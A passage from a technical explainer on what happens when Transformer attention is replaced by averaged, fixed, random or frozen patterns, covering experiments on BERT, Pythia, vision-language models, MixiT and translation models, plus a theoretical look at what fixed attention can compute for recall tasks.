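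The gains may come from how the heads are selected. Training doesn't push λ away from 0.5 for a head that makes no difference to the task, so the lowest values should belong to heads for which the average works better than the computed pattern. Replacing those heads adapts the encoder slightly to the task, while the unmodified encoder stays frozen.

There is also no test of removing the same half of the heads entirely, and the pruning studies suggest that such encoders have more heads than they need. Replacing all heads is better evidence about fixed patterns, because the zeroed version provides a baseline.

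### A larger loss on hidden words

All but one of the base encoders had learned by predicting hidden words, and replacing attention with averages hurt performance much more on this task. Hassid and colleagues measured the effect on Wikipedia articles. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa started with a log perplexity of around 2, and replacing all attention patterns raised it by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by 2.7 to 4.5.

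The researchers think these encoders adapt less well to a change in their architecture when predicting hidden words because they are specialised for that pretraining task, not because it needs more attention than other tasks. They tested this on ELECTRA, the exception, which was pretrained to spot words that another network had swapped in. ELECTRA does about as well as the others on ordinary tasks but is much worse at predicting hidden words, with a log perplexity of 3.51. Fixing its attention patterns raised that by only 0.44.

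ELECTRA's result fits the explanation, but it would also fit the opposite one, because a model that predicts hidden words badly may use little context and so lose little when its attention is averaged. Models trained with fixed patterns provide better evidence. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gMLP without its multiplication had a perplexity only 21% higher than BERT's. The texts and models differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between 21% and a threefold increase. Most of the damage in the trained encoders therefore seems to come from the sudden change in attention rather than from an inability of fixed patterns to handle the task.

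### Do better models rely more on attention?

When Hassid and colleagues fixed all the attention patterns in the six encoders, those with the highest original scores lost the largest percentage of their score. The researchers suggest that better models may succeed partly because they make more use of input-dependent attention.

The exact scores for the two versions of RoBERTa make the idea more concrete. Averaged over the six tasks, they are:

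| | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Averaged patterns | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Heads zeroed | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The large model is better only with its attention intact. With averaged patterns, its extra layers and heads bring nothing, and the recovered share falls from 67% to 58%. (These shares use the average scores before rounding.)

However, six encoders are a small sample, and they are not independent because they are base and large versions of only three designs. The three families also differ in their pretraining, so a trend across them could have several causes. Large models may also lose more because they have more layers. Each layer with averaged patterns passes on vectors that differ slightly from those in training, and these errors can build up over 24 layers instead of 12. A large model's performance could therefore drop more even if the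 model had not relied more on input-dependent attention weights.

### Averaging by word instead of by position

Pythia models are better suited to testing whether size has an effect, because they share the same design and training data. Adler and colleagues replaced the attention in Pythia models of three sizes (160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters) at 19 points in training. Their averages depend on the types of the tokens, not their positions, as in the earlier example with "dogs" and "cats".

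At each checkpoint, they estimate every head's table anew from two million tokens of web text. If W(s, t) is the entry for a token of type s attending to one occurrence of type t, and t has occurred n(t) times so far, the share of attention that goes to t is

```
share(s, t) = n(t) · W(s, t) / Σ n(u) · W(s, u)     over all types u in the text so far
```

The head's output is then the sum of share(s, t) · μ(t), where μ(t) is the average value vector of type t over the whole sample.

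Because a head ignores word order, it gives the same output at "and" for "the dog bit the man and" as for "the man bit the dog and". Using average values also removes the information each word has gained from its context, so "bank" contributes the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans. In an ordinary model, the lower layers would already have given the two uses different vectors.

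The replacement applies only at the 1,000 most common token types, which make up about 65% of the positions in a text. At these positions, the model's prediction can depend only on the current word and on how often other types came before it. Rare types share a single entry in the table and a single value vector, so the prediction at a common word can't depend on which names the text has mentioned. The model keeps its own attention at the remaining 35% of positions. Adler and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smallest model with 2,000 and 4,000 types, which cover 72% and 80% of positions. The timing of the results stayed the same, and the losses late in training grew as the replacement covered more positions.

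### The first hundred steps

During about the first hundred training steps, replacing attention with an average changes the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms, and one extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.) By the end of those steps the loss has fallen by more than three nats, and none of that improvement requires word order or context-specific attention.

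This is less surprising because heads at that stage attend to everything almost equally, so averaging their weights changes little. Adler and colleagues found that a head's weights differ between token types by a factor of only about 1.5 at the start of training, as they would with random query and key matrices, and by a factor of more than 20 at the end. The table of averages hardly changes up to step 128, so the early learning must happen in the word vectors, the value path and the feed-forward layers. The result also covers only 100 steps, or 0.07% of Pythia's full training run.

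In the smallest model, the loss with averages starts to differ from the true loss between steps 128 and 256. In all three models, the gap widens steeply before and during steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia's induction heads form. These heads depend on word order, which the averages leave out. The shift happens at the same point in all three, although the largest model has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. Adler and colleagues conclude that the timing depends on the amount of training data, not on model size.

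The number of training steps might matter as much as the number of tokens. The Pythia models all process 2.1 million tokens per step, so comparing them can't separate the two. OLMo-2-7B, from another family, processes twice as many. At its earliest public checkpoint, after 0.63 billion tokens, the gap was still only 0.003 nats, although Pythia had begun to depart from its averages by that many tokens. But that checkpoint is at about step 150, roughly where Pythia's departure begins. The number of steps fits this result better than the number of tokens, though it is only one data point.

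After the induction heads form, the averages become a worse substitute in absolute terms. In the 160-million-parameter model, the loss with averages was lowest at step 2,000, rose until step 32,000, and then fell somewhat by the end of training. Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they fixed a quarter of the heads by position at different points in training.

### Larger models are no better with averaged attention

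Late in training, the true loss is lower for the larger Pythia models, but the loss with averages is about the same for all three. Adler and colleagues also compared two of them with OLMo-2-7B after about 100 billion training tokens:

| Model | True loss | Loss with averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.85 | 5.34 | 2.49 |
| Pythia-12B | 2.65 | 5.46 | 2.81 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.41 | 5.07 | 2.66 |

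Replacing attention with an average raises perplexity from 14 to 235 in Pythia-12B and from 17 to 208 in Pythia-1.4B. Adler and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the text limit what averages can achieve, whichever model they come from. If so, the gains of larger models would come entirely from context-specific processing.

The two versions of RoBERTa show the same thing on a small scale, since their scores with averaged patterns are also equal. The Pythia experiments compare model sizes more cleanly and extend the result to generative models and a different kind of average. They make it much more credible that better models rely more on context. But they don't establish the narrower claim that better models rely more on input-dependent attention weights, because Adler and colleagues also replaced the values and discarded the word order. For example, a head that always attends to the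 previous token has a pattern fixed by position, which PAPA would preserve almost perfectly but an average by type destroys.

To test how much token order matters, they measured how much the next-token loss on single prompts rises under two changes. One replaces the model's attention with an average, and the other keeps the model's own attention but puts the earlier tokens in random order. They used four kinds of prompt: ordinary web text, random tokens with a repeated stretch (so that the next token is a copy), five worked examples of a simple task such as giving opposites, and random tokens without a repeat. Each figure is an average over 48 or 60 prompts.

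| Prompt | GPT-2: averages | GPT-2: shuffled | Gemma-2-2B: averages | Gemma-2-2B: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | +2.36 | +2.53 | +2.36 | +2.72 |
| Repeated random tokens | +9.19 | +7.09 | +14.01 | +5.03 |
| Worked examples | +9.90 | +5.86 | +18.02 | +6.33 |
| Random tokens, no repeat | −0.82 | +0.20 | +2.00 | +0.21 |

On web text, averaging attention raises the loss slightly less than shuffling the words does. Losing word order could therefore account for most of the increase on ordinary text, and a fixed pattern based on position would keep much of that order. The loss rises far less in models trained with such patterns. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, using the fixed web-text pattern in every layer raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.73 nats, though the model was smaller and had been trained with the pattern from the start.

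Replacing attention with an average does great damage on prompts that require copying or working out a task. For GPT-2 on repeated tokens, the loss rises by 9.19 nats, which means that the probability of the right token falls by a factor of nearly 10,000. This agrees with the failures of fixed patterns on recall tests. Adler and colleagues think the averages are most useful on such prompts, as a reference point for finding heads that process context.

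Averaged attention also seems to harm Gemma in ways other than removing useful information from the context. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries, so a model that gave each the same probability would have a loss of 12.5 nats. With averaged attention, Gemma's loss rises by 14 and 18 nats, which puts it above that level, so the network must be giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. On random tokens without a repeat, where the context contains nothing that helps prediction, the loss still rises by 2 nats, nearly as much as on web text. Random text is unusual input for a table made from web pages, so this result may not carry over to normal text. But some of the gap in the larger models may likewise arise because layers handle unfamiliar vectors badly, and not because useful information is missing.

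Such averages describe typical behaviour quite accurately. Adler and colleagues used a closely related table to predict, from the bare word vectors, the average vector of each common token type in every layer of a trained model. The cosine similarity between predicted and real averages was 0.91 in GPT-2 and 0.82 in Qwen-3-14B, compared with 0.80 and 0.52 when they processed each type without any context. A table can therefore predict a word's average vector well and still be a poor replacement for attention in any particular sentence.

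### Noise in place of attention scores

A recent study of vision-language models seems to show the opposite. These models answer questions about images, which they receive as a series of image tokens in the same sequence as the words. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced attention scores in trained models with random noise. Accuracy rose in 24 of 28 comparisons, covering four models and seven benchmarks, and never fell by more than 0.52 points.

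They also tried two other substitutes. One is the attention of the separate network that first processes the image, and the other is a measure of how much detail each image patch contains, based on its edges and variations in brightness. Both take little compute compared with the query-key computation, but they are not fixed patterns because they depend on the current image. Only the noise is independent of the input. The differences between the three are small. On RealWorldQA, a set of 765 questions about everyday photos, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B scored 66.5% with noise, 66.5% with image detail, 66.1% with the image network's attention, and 65.8% unmodified, so the gain from noise was six questions.

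Xi and colleagues replaced attention in 30% of the heads in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they replaced it in 60% of the heads in six of the 32 layers, or about 11% of all heads. They ranked heads by the share of their attention that goes to text and left the highest-ranked heads unchanged. They chose the layers and heads by comparing scores on VMC-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, which also contains questions from three of the others. Some of the small gains may therefore come from this selection.

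Results are much worse outside the selected heads. This table shows accuracy on VMC-Bench.

| Model | Unmodified | Noise in selected heads | Noise in all heads of the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 74.3% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.7% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.8% | 67.8% | 30.1% |

The early layers are especially sensitive. Accuracy fell to 36.3% when the noise was in layers 2 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B instead of layers 18 to 23. Scores also varied widely among models further trained from Qwen. Orsta-7B scored 60.4% with noise in a middle group of heads and 8.7% with noise in all heads, below what random guessing would score on multiple-choice questions. Another Qwen-based model, trained to check its own answers, scored below 1% whichever heads received the noise.

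Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the attention these models compute for images is redundant, and argue that this is partly because it is often directed at the wrong parts of the image. When models were asked whether an object was present, 4.2% of the strong attention links between image patches involved that object in wrong answers, compared with 13.1% in correct answers. If attention to the image is often misdirected, replacing it should do little harm. But these results also suggest that well-directed attention helps, and replacing attention could make some answers worse and others better while barely changing the benchmark score.

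The study did not test the model with the selected heads removed. Noise scores produce a rough, uneven average of the tokens, and without that comparison it is unclear whether the average helps the model or the heads are unnecessary. Li and colleagues made this comparison in a text model and found that removing the heads made little difference.

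## Freezing one component at a time to see which does the work

Replacing attention in a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but not which parts of a network need training. To find out, researchers freeze one part at its random initial values and train the rest. If the network still learns the task, the frozen part did not need training.

The most important component varied across these experiments. In one set of small models, freezing the MLPs mostly harmed memorising facts, while a random fixed attention pattern mostly harmed looking things up. In other models, the ranking of components changed with the task and the size of each component.

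### Four versions of a small language model

Dong and colleagues trained four versions of a network built like Llama, a family of open language models:

- The ordinary version trains every part.
- The frozen query-key version keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values.
- The frozen-MLP version does the same with its feed-forward layers.
- MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, has no queries or keys. Each head has a random fixed pattern, and training changes everything else, including the value path.

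Only MixiT has fixed patterns. In the frozen query-key version, the patterns still depend on the text, and training can shape them indirectly by changing the vectors that the frozen matrices multiply. Suppose a frozen key matrix turns a vector (a, b) into the key 0.3a − 1.1b. Training can't change 0.3 or 1.1, but if "dogs" needs a key of 2, training can change its vector to (3, −1). However, every other head and the MLP then have to work with that vector too.

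This indirect route is enough to build an induction head. Dong and colleagues found one in the second layer of a two-layer network with frozen queries and keys, supported by a first-layer head in which each token attends to the previous one.

| Test | Ordinary | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
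| Are the parentheses balanced? | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16 | 22 | 42 |
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | 21 | 24 | 59 |

MixiT does well where the useful information is always in the same place or where its place hardly matters. In the addition of two ten-digit numbers, the digits to be added together are always at the same positions, and the sentiment of a review depends largely on which words it contains. In the retrieval test, by contrast, the right position is different each time. MixiT began to struggle when sequences could contain 20 key-value pairs, and the frozen query-key version when they could contain 40. The frozen-MLP and ordinary versions solved the task at every length tested.

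On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the log perplexity is 3.05 for the ordinary version, 3.16 for the frozen query-key version and 4.08 for the third. The frozen query-key version's perplexity is 12% higher than the ordinary one's, which is easy to miss on a log scale, and on Wikipedia text it is 34% higher. By contrast, fixing a quarter of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity by less than 1% in the experiments on individual heads. The models read only 256 tokens at a time, so they had little distant text to use.

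Freezing queries and keys made training 24% faster, but the comparison gives every version the same number of steps. With equal training time, the gap would probably be smaller. Dong and colleagues did not test a frozen-MLP version on language modelling, so their results can't show whether MLPs or attention weights matter more for predicting ordinary text.

### Memorising random facts

To measure memory, Dong and colleagues made up 262,144 facts, each of which assigns a random number from 1 to 512 to a key. Because the assignments follow no rule, a model can only learn them by heart. Each fact takes 9 bits to store (2⁹ = 512), so the storage per trainable parameter is

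```
bits per parameter = 9 · 262,144 · accuracy / number of trainable parameters
```

| Version | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen MLPs | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLPs does by far the most damage, and Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs are largely responsible for memorisation. But the MLPs contain half of the trainable parameters, while the query and key matrices contain only 8%. The model loses 4.8 bits of storage per frozen MLP parameter and 11 per frozen query or key parameter, so by that measure the query and key parameters matter more.

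The results also depend on network size. In a larger network, the ordinary version, MixiT and the frozen query-key version all memorised every fact. The ordinary version memorised every fact even in the small network, so it may have been able to memorise more, and the true losses from freezing could be larger than those measured.

One version of the paper is titled *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*. The best evidence for this claim is that the two interventions fail on different tasks. The network with frozen MLPs retrieves perfectly but memorises only 19% of the facts, whereas MixiT memorises 67% but scores only 11% on retrieval. If one network were simply worse at learning, it would do worse on both tasks.

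It is less clear whether the same division holds in large language models. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) bypassed attention in selected layers of trained models while leaving their MLPs intact, and found that attention in the deeper layers was mainly responsible for memorisation. Reproducing passages of training text may involve different parts of a network than storing unrelated numbers. It probably relies more on context, since each word of a memorised passage depends on the words before it.

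### Why MixiT overstates the cost of a fixed pattern

MixiT's perplexity on FineWeb-Edu is 2.8 times that of the ordinary version, but not all of this gap comes from ignoring the input. Its pattern is random, with some negative weights, so it doesn't favour useful positions such as the previous token. MixiT also has no queries or keys, so it can't use Llama's method of encoding distances between tokens and learns a separate vector for every position.

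The random weights may also be very small. In the paper's mathematical analysis, their standard deviation is 1/√(nm), where n is the length of the vectors and m is the number of tokens. The language models use vectors of length 512 and texts of 256 tokens, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.003, while each token's weight on itself is about 1. If the trained models use the same scale, each head's output for a token is mostly that token's own value, with very little from the other tokens.

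A network could still recover that trace by subtracting one head's output from another's. Suppose two heads carry the same content and give the previous token weights of 0.003 and −0.002. Subtracting their outputs nearly cancels the current token's value and leaves 0.005 times the previous token's value, which later layers can amplify. More heads allow more such combinations, and MixiT performs better with more heads on some tasks. Its accuracy on parentheses rose from 78% with four heads to 92% with 256. On decimal addition, it scored 35% with 16 heads and 100% in its best configuration, which has 64.

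Other studies confirm that randomness itself hurts performance. In the FNet experiments, learned fixed matrices did far better than random ones. Xue and colleagues' patterns, which don't depend on the input but do change during training, also raised the loss on Wikipedia text less than MixiT's did (by 0.73 to 0.80 nats, against 0.95), although the models differ in many other ways. The failure at retrieval is more clearly due to the pattern being fixed.

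### Freezing parts of a translation model

In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) froze the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the embeddings at random values, separately and in pairs. Embeddings are the vectors that represent words before the first layer, and these models also use them to score possible output words. Freezing the attention layers fixes the value matrices as well as the query and key matrices, but the attention patterns still depend on the text.

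| What training can change | Turkish-English, 213 million parameters (BLEU) | Turkish-English, 63 million (BLEU) | English language model (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24.3 | 23.9 | 37.4 |
| All but the embeddings | 22.6 | 22.3 | 118.4 |
| All but attention | 22.3 | 20.5 | 47.5 |
| All but the feed-forward layers | 23.2 | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| Only attention | 21.5 | 20.0 | 209.3 |
| Only the feed-forward layers | 20.8 | 17.5 | 157.3 |
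| Only the embeddings | 4.4 | 3.9 | 131.7 |

In translation, training attention matters somewhat more than training the feed-forward layers, and training only the embeddings is not enough. In language modelling, freezing the embeddings hurts performance most, and training only the embeddings works better than training only attention or only the feed-forward layers.

Some of the damage from frozen embeddings may come from slow learning. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes a language model whose frozen embeddings came from images of random black and white pixels. The model still learned, but took five to ten times as long.

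In translation, which component seems more important depends partly on how much capacity each has to learn. When Bogoychev reduced the feed-forward layers to a quarter of their usual width, freezing them lowered BLEU by only 0.2, while freezing attention lowered it by 3.1. With the feed-forward layers at full width and the query and key matrices at an eighth of their usual size, freezing attention lowered BLEU by 1.3, while freezing the feed-forward layers lowered it by 3.0.

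Bogoychev infers that attention and feed-forward layers are mostly interchangeable. This can only be true of what they learn, because feed-forward layers can't move information between tokens, and attention layers still do so when frozen. The random matrices in the frozen attention layers are also useful, since the score fell from 22.3 to 19.4 when they were replaced with matrices that copy their input. The same change to frozen feed-forward layers only lowered the score from 23.2 to 22.9.

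Another experiment froze the feed-forward layers and trained only one type of attention at a time. Training only cross-attention gave 18.1 BLEU, while training only self-attention gave 10.3. This agrees with the hard-coding experiments, in which cross-attention was much harder to replace than self-attention.

### Networks with nothing trained inside

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze all the attention and MLP layers of a Transformer. They trained only the input vectors for words and positions and the output matrix that scores words. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on modular addition, decimal addition, balanced parentheses and retrieval from up to 30 key-value pairs.

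Trained MLPs are neither necessary nor sufficient for retrieval. MixiT fails at it even with a trainable value path and MLPs, while a random Transformer succeeds with both frozen because its attention patterns respond to the input. Zhong and Andreas found patterns like those of induction heads in these random networks.

Their explanation is that a wide random network already computes many different functions, each on a different small set of directions in its vector space, and that training the embeddings moves the inputs into the directions where it computes the right one. On modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the input vectors of random networks with trained embeddings, compared with 42% in fully trained networks. The method needs many spare dimensions, and with vectors of only 16 numbers, the random networks scored 1% on the same task,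 while fully trained networks scored 97%.

Tasks that need many directions at once are much harder for random networks. On a memorisation test like the one above, they learned 5% of the facts, compared with 81% for fully trained networks. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, their loss was 2.64 (perplexity 14), compared with 1.35 (perplexity 3.9) for fully trained networks. A fully trained network with about 0.7 million parameters did as well as a random one with about 10 million trainable parameters. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

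Random networks also get worse with depth. Dong and colleagues found that random networks' accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight, while MixiT stayed at 100% even with 16. In deep random networks, the vectors of different tokens become increasingly alike. Depth may also explain the poor results in *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which tested six random layers on predicting a cellular automaton. The training loss never fell below the level of random guessing in 50,000 steps, although six frozen layers from a pretrained Gemma model were enough to learn the task.

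### Copying only the attention patterns

Work on image classifiers seems to support the opposite view, that attention patterns are the part worth keeping. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) used a large Transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images as the teacher for a student of the same design. The student used the attention patterns the teacher computed for each image in place of its own, but had to learn its value path and MLPs from scratch.

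A network trained from scratch classified 83.0% of ImageNet images correctly. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a pretrained teacher network raised this to 85.7%, and copying only the teacher's attention patterns into a student network gave 85.1%, or 78% of the improvement. When the student was instead trained to reproduce the teacher's patterns, it reached 85.7% and didn't need the teacher after training. Its internal vectors were no more similar to those of the fine-tuned teacher than the vectors of a network trained from scratch, so it had not simply rebuilt the teacher.

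None of these patterns are fixed, because the teacher computes new ones for each image. The experiment shows that good input-dependent patterns help a network learn, but it doesn't show that a network without them would fail. With patterns from an untrained teacher, the student reached 72.7% accuracy, ten points lower than when trained from scratch. This suggests that good patterns are important, but the student still reached 88% of the from-scratch accuracy even though it never learned where to attend.

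The benefit of copying is also less general than the main result suggests. With a teacher pretrained on COCO, a different set of photographs, copying gave 83.1% and fine-tuning gave 85.2%. With a smaller teacher and student, copying did slightly worse than training from scratch (82.0% against 82.5%).

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Students that received attention from teachers in four families, including the widely used CLIP and DINOv2, did worse than students trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. These teachers have scaling, normalisation or position components that the standard student lacks. When the researchers added these components to the student, with random starting values, transfer improved accuracy for all four families.

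Qin and colleagues also initialized a student with either the attention parameters or the MLP parameters of a teacher, then trained the whole student. With DeiT as the teacher, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7% using the attention parameters and from 66.0% to 77.7% using the MLP parameters. With CLIP as the teacher, the attention parameters lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and the MLP parameters raised it by 4.4 points.

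So copying attention patterns makes attention look decisive, while copying parameters makes the MLPs look more important. Copying parameters doesn't transfer the teacher's patterns, because a pretrained query matrix produces them only if its inputs resemble those it had in the teacher. The student's other layers start from random values and don't supply such inputs.

### Why "the power is in the MLPs" does not follow

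Freezing only attention or only the MLPs understates most of what that component normally contributes, because the other can learn most of what it would have learned. In Bogoychev's large translation model, freezing attention lowers BLEU by 2.0 and freezing the MLPs lowers it by 1.1. If their contributions were separate, freezing both would lower BLEU by about 3.1, but the drop is 19.9. The high performance that remains with fixed attention patterns therefore doesn't show that a Transformer's power lies in its MLPs, and the same reasoning applied to frozen MLPs would wrongly attribute that power to attention.

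This compensation happens during training, but trained models can also compensate immediately when a part is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual heads, though it was imperfect and noisy.

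*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that earlier work traced this compensation partly to layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the vector, the rescaling automatically makes the remaining contributions larger. A small drop in performance after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head contributed little.

Freezing a component can also appear harmless because the model never learned to use it well. Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, trained Transformers on five tasks from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with long inputs. On four of them, freezing all attention parameters at random values did not lower accuracy, and on one of these, classifying small images, accuracy rose from 50% to 54%. On the fifth task, Pathfinder, where the model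 has to judge whether a line connects two points, accuracy fell to chance.

The same networks did much better when they first learned to fill in hidden parts of the training inputs. On the images, accuracy rose to 72%. Coser and colleagues then kept some of the parameters from this first stage and randomly reset the rest before training on the labels. Keeping attention, normalisation and the input layer gave 71%. Keeping the MLPs instead of attention gave 50%, no better than starting from scratch. Attention had seemed useless for this task because the networks did not learn where to attend from the labels alone.

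Keeping attention without the normalisation and input layer gave only 53%, probably because the pretrained matrices then received vectors unlike those they were trained on, as in the experiments with image teachers. To reduce this problem, Coser and colleagues repeated the test in single-layer networks, where the pretrained query and key matrices accounted for the improvement on their own.

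## What fixed attention can and cannot compute

With fixed attention patterns, the feed-forward layers have to select what matters in a particular text, and they can do so only if everything that might be relevant has already reached the token's vector. This takes little computation when the useful tokens are always in the same place, but looking something up in the text usually requires a wider vector or more layers.

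### Why the feed-forward layers do the choosing

With a fixed pattern P, a head contributes

```
head(X) = P X W
```

The rows of X are the token vectors, and W is the head's value matrix multiplied by its part of the output matrix. Neither the fixed pattern P nor W depends on the text, so before normalisation the head is linear in X. In the example "dogs chase cats", replacing "dogs" with "wolves" raises the first value by 6. With the fixed pattern, this adds 2 to the output at "cats" whatever the other words are, whereas with computed weights the change depends on them.

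Two fixed layers with nothing between them collapse into one:

```
P₂ (P₁ X W₁) W₂ = (P₂P₁) X (W₁W₂)
```

Several heads per layer give a sum of such terms, which is still linear. All the nonlinearity has to come from normalisation and the feed-forward layers. (gMLP is an exception, because it multiplies the mixed vectors by the current token's own.)

A linear step can't make choices. Suppose a token must copy the number one position back if its own number a is 1, and the number two positions back if a is 0. If those two numbers are p and q, the output is a·p + (1 − a)·q, which contains products of inputs. An ordinary attention head can do this by computing its weights from a. A fixed layer can use two heads to fetch both numbers and leave the choice to the MLP. For numbers between 0 and 10, this formula works:

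```
output = max(0, p − 10(1 − a)) + max(0, q − 10a)
```

With p = 4 and q = 7, it gives 4 when a is 1 and 7 when a is 0.

The attention layers of MixiT, Dong and colleagues' network with random fixed patterns, are linear, so they cannot by themselves approximate nonlinear functions such as that of an induction head. Dong and colleagues infer that the whole network cannot either, but it also has trained MLPs, which are nonlinear. In principle, a fixed layer with one head per position could copy the entire text into each token's vector, if the vector grew with the text, and a large enough MLP could then compute any continuous function of the text.

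### How far local patterns reach

A head that always attends to the previous token gives each position information about two tokens. The MLP can then act as a lookup table of which words tend to follow that pair. If the second layer attends two tokens back, each position has information about four tokens, and a third layer that attends four back raises this to eight. The number doubles with each layer, so ten layers cover 1,024 tokens, although the information about all those tokens has to fit in a vector that stays the same size.

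Many language tasks need only a few of these tokens. "Record" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to", so a previous-token head and an MLP can tag it correctly. Subject-verb agreement is harder because the distance between subject and verb varies. After "the keys to the cabinet", the verb must be plural to agree with "keys". A head at "cabinet" that attends three tokens back would attend to "keys", but it would miss "keys" in "the keys to the old cabinet". The network could instead mark "keys" as a plural subject and pass the marker one token to the right in each layer, with the MLPs determining where it stops. Longer distances would then need more layers, which may be why the hard-coded translation model of You and colleagues fell further behind on agreement as the distance grew.

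In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained several language model designs on 10 billion tokens of mixed text and measured separately how well they predict tokens that require a lookup and tokens that don't. One design uses only long convolutions, which are fixed patterns whose weights depend on distance, with a separate pattern for each entry of the vector. Two others, H3 and Hyena, add a multiplication much like gMLP's.

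The researchers counted a token as a lookup if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text and is rare in the training data, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. Lookups make up 6.4% of all tokens. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | Repeated rare pairs | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.98 | 10.62 |
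| Fixed convolutions | 13.27 | 13.12 |
| H3 (with multiplication) | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Hyena (with multiplication) | 3.83 | 10.75 |

Replacing attention with fixed convolutions raises perplexity by 24% on ordinary tokens and nearly sevenfold on repeated pairs. Adding multiplication removes most of the difference on ordinary tokens and much of it on repeated pairs. The remaining difference on repeated pairs is hard to remove by adding parameters. A Transformer with 70 million parameters reaches a perplexity of 2.41 on these pairs, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

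Lookups account for only about 40% of the total gap in loss between the fixed convolutions and attention, so a plain fixed pattern also performs worse than attention on ordinary text.

### Recalling one of four pairs

Suppose a model reads "k 4 m 8 t 2 p 7 m" and must answer 8, the value that belongs to "m". An induction circuit solves this in two layers. In the first, every token attends to the previous one and adds it to its own vector. In the second, the final "m" looks for a token that "m" precedes. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, the weights are:

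| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | k | 4 | m | 8 | t | 2 | p | 7 | m |
| Previous token, added by layer 1 | | k | 4 | m | 8 | t | 2 | p | 7 |
| Score for the final "m" in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The head copies the 8 from position 4. If the query were "t", nearly all the weight would go to position 6 instead.

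Arora and colleagues prove that two attention layers are enough for recall. In their construction, the first layer uses a fixed pattern that shifts each value onto its key, so only the second layer needs attention weights that depend on the text. The number of parameters depends on the size of the vocabulary but not on the length of the text. The construction helps explain why models with some fixed layers or heads can still do recall, as the partly frozen models of Li and colleagues did.

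Now suppose the second layer has a fixed pattern too. The final token's attention weights are then the same whether it is "k", "m", "t" or "p". The vectors it collects from the other tokens are also the same, because earlier positions in a left-to-right model have no access to the query. Together, those vectors must therefore contain the answers to all four possible queries. A plain average of the four values is not enough, since "k 8 m 4 t 2 p 7" has the same average, 5.25. Eight heads could fetch the four keys and four values separately, and the MLP could then find the match. But 64 pairs would need 128 heads, or some way of packing several items into one vector.

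A simple count gives a minimum width. If there are n known keys and each can have any of v values, the incoming vectors must distinguish vⁿ cases, which takes n · log₂ v bits. Each of L layers delivers a vector of d numbers, and each number holds b bits, so

```
L · d · b  ≥  n · log₂ v
```

The required width d therefore grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Four digits take 13.3 bits and 64 digits take 213. With computed attention, one digit's 3.3 bits are enough for any number of pairs, because the query selects the value before attention moves it.

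This minimum is very easy to meet. By this count, a two-layer model with vectors of 64 numbers at 16 bits each could have room for 616 digits. MixiT's vectors had 1,024 numbers and the sequences had at most 30 pairs, so lack of room can't explain its failure at recall. Besides having enough room, the network would have to store the pairs without mixing them up, and the MLP at a single position would have to compare the query with every key.

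The argument doesn't apply to encoders, where tokens also receive information from later positions. With one query that always comes last, a fixed pattern can solve the four-pair example in two layers:

1. In the first layer, one head gives each value the key before it, and another gives every position the final "m".
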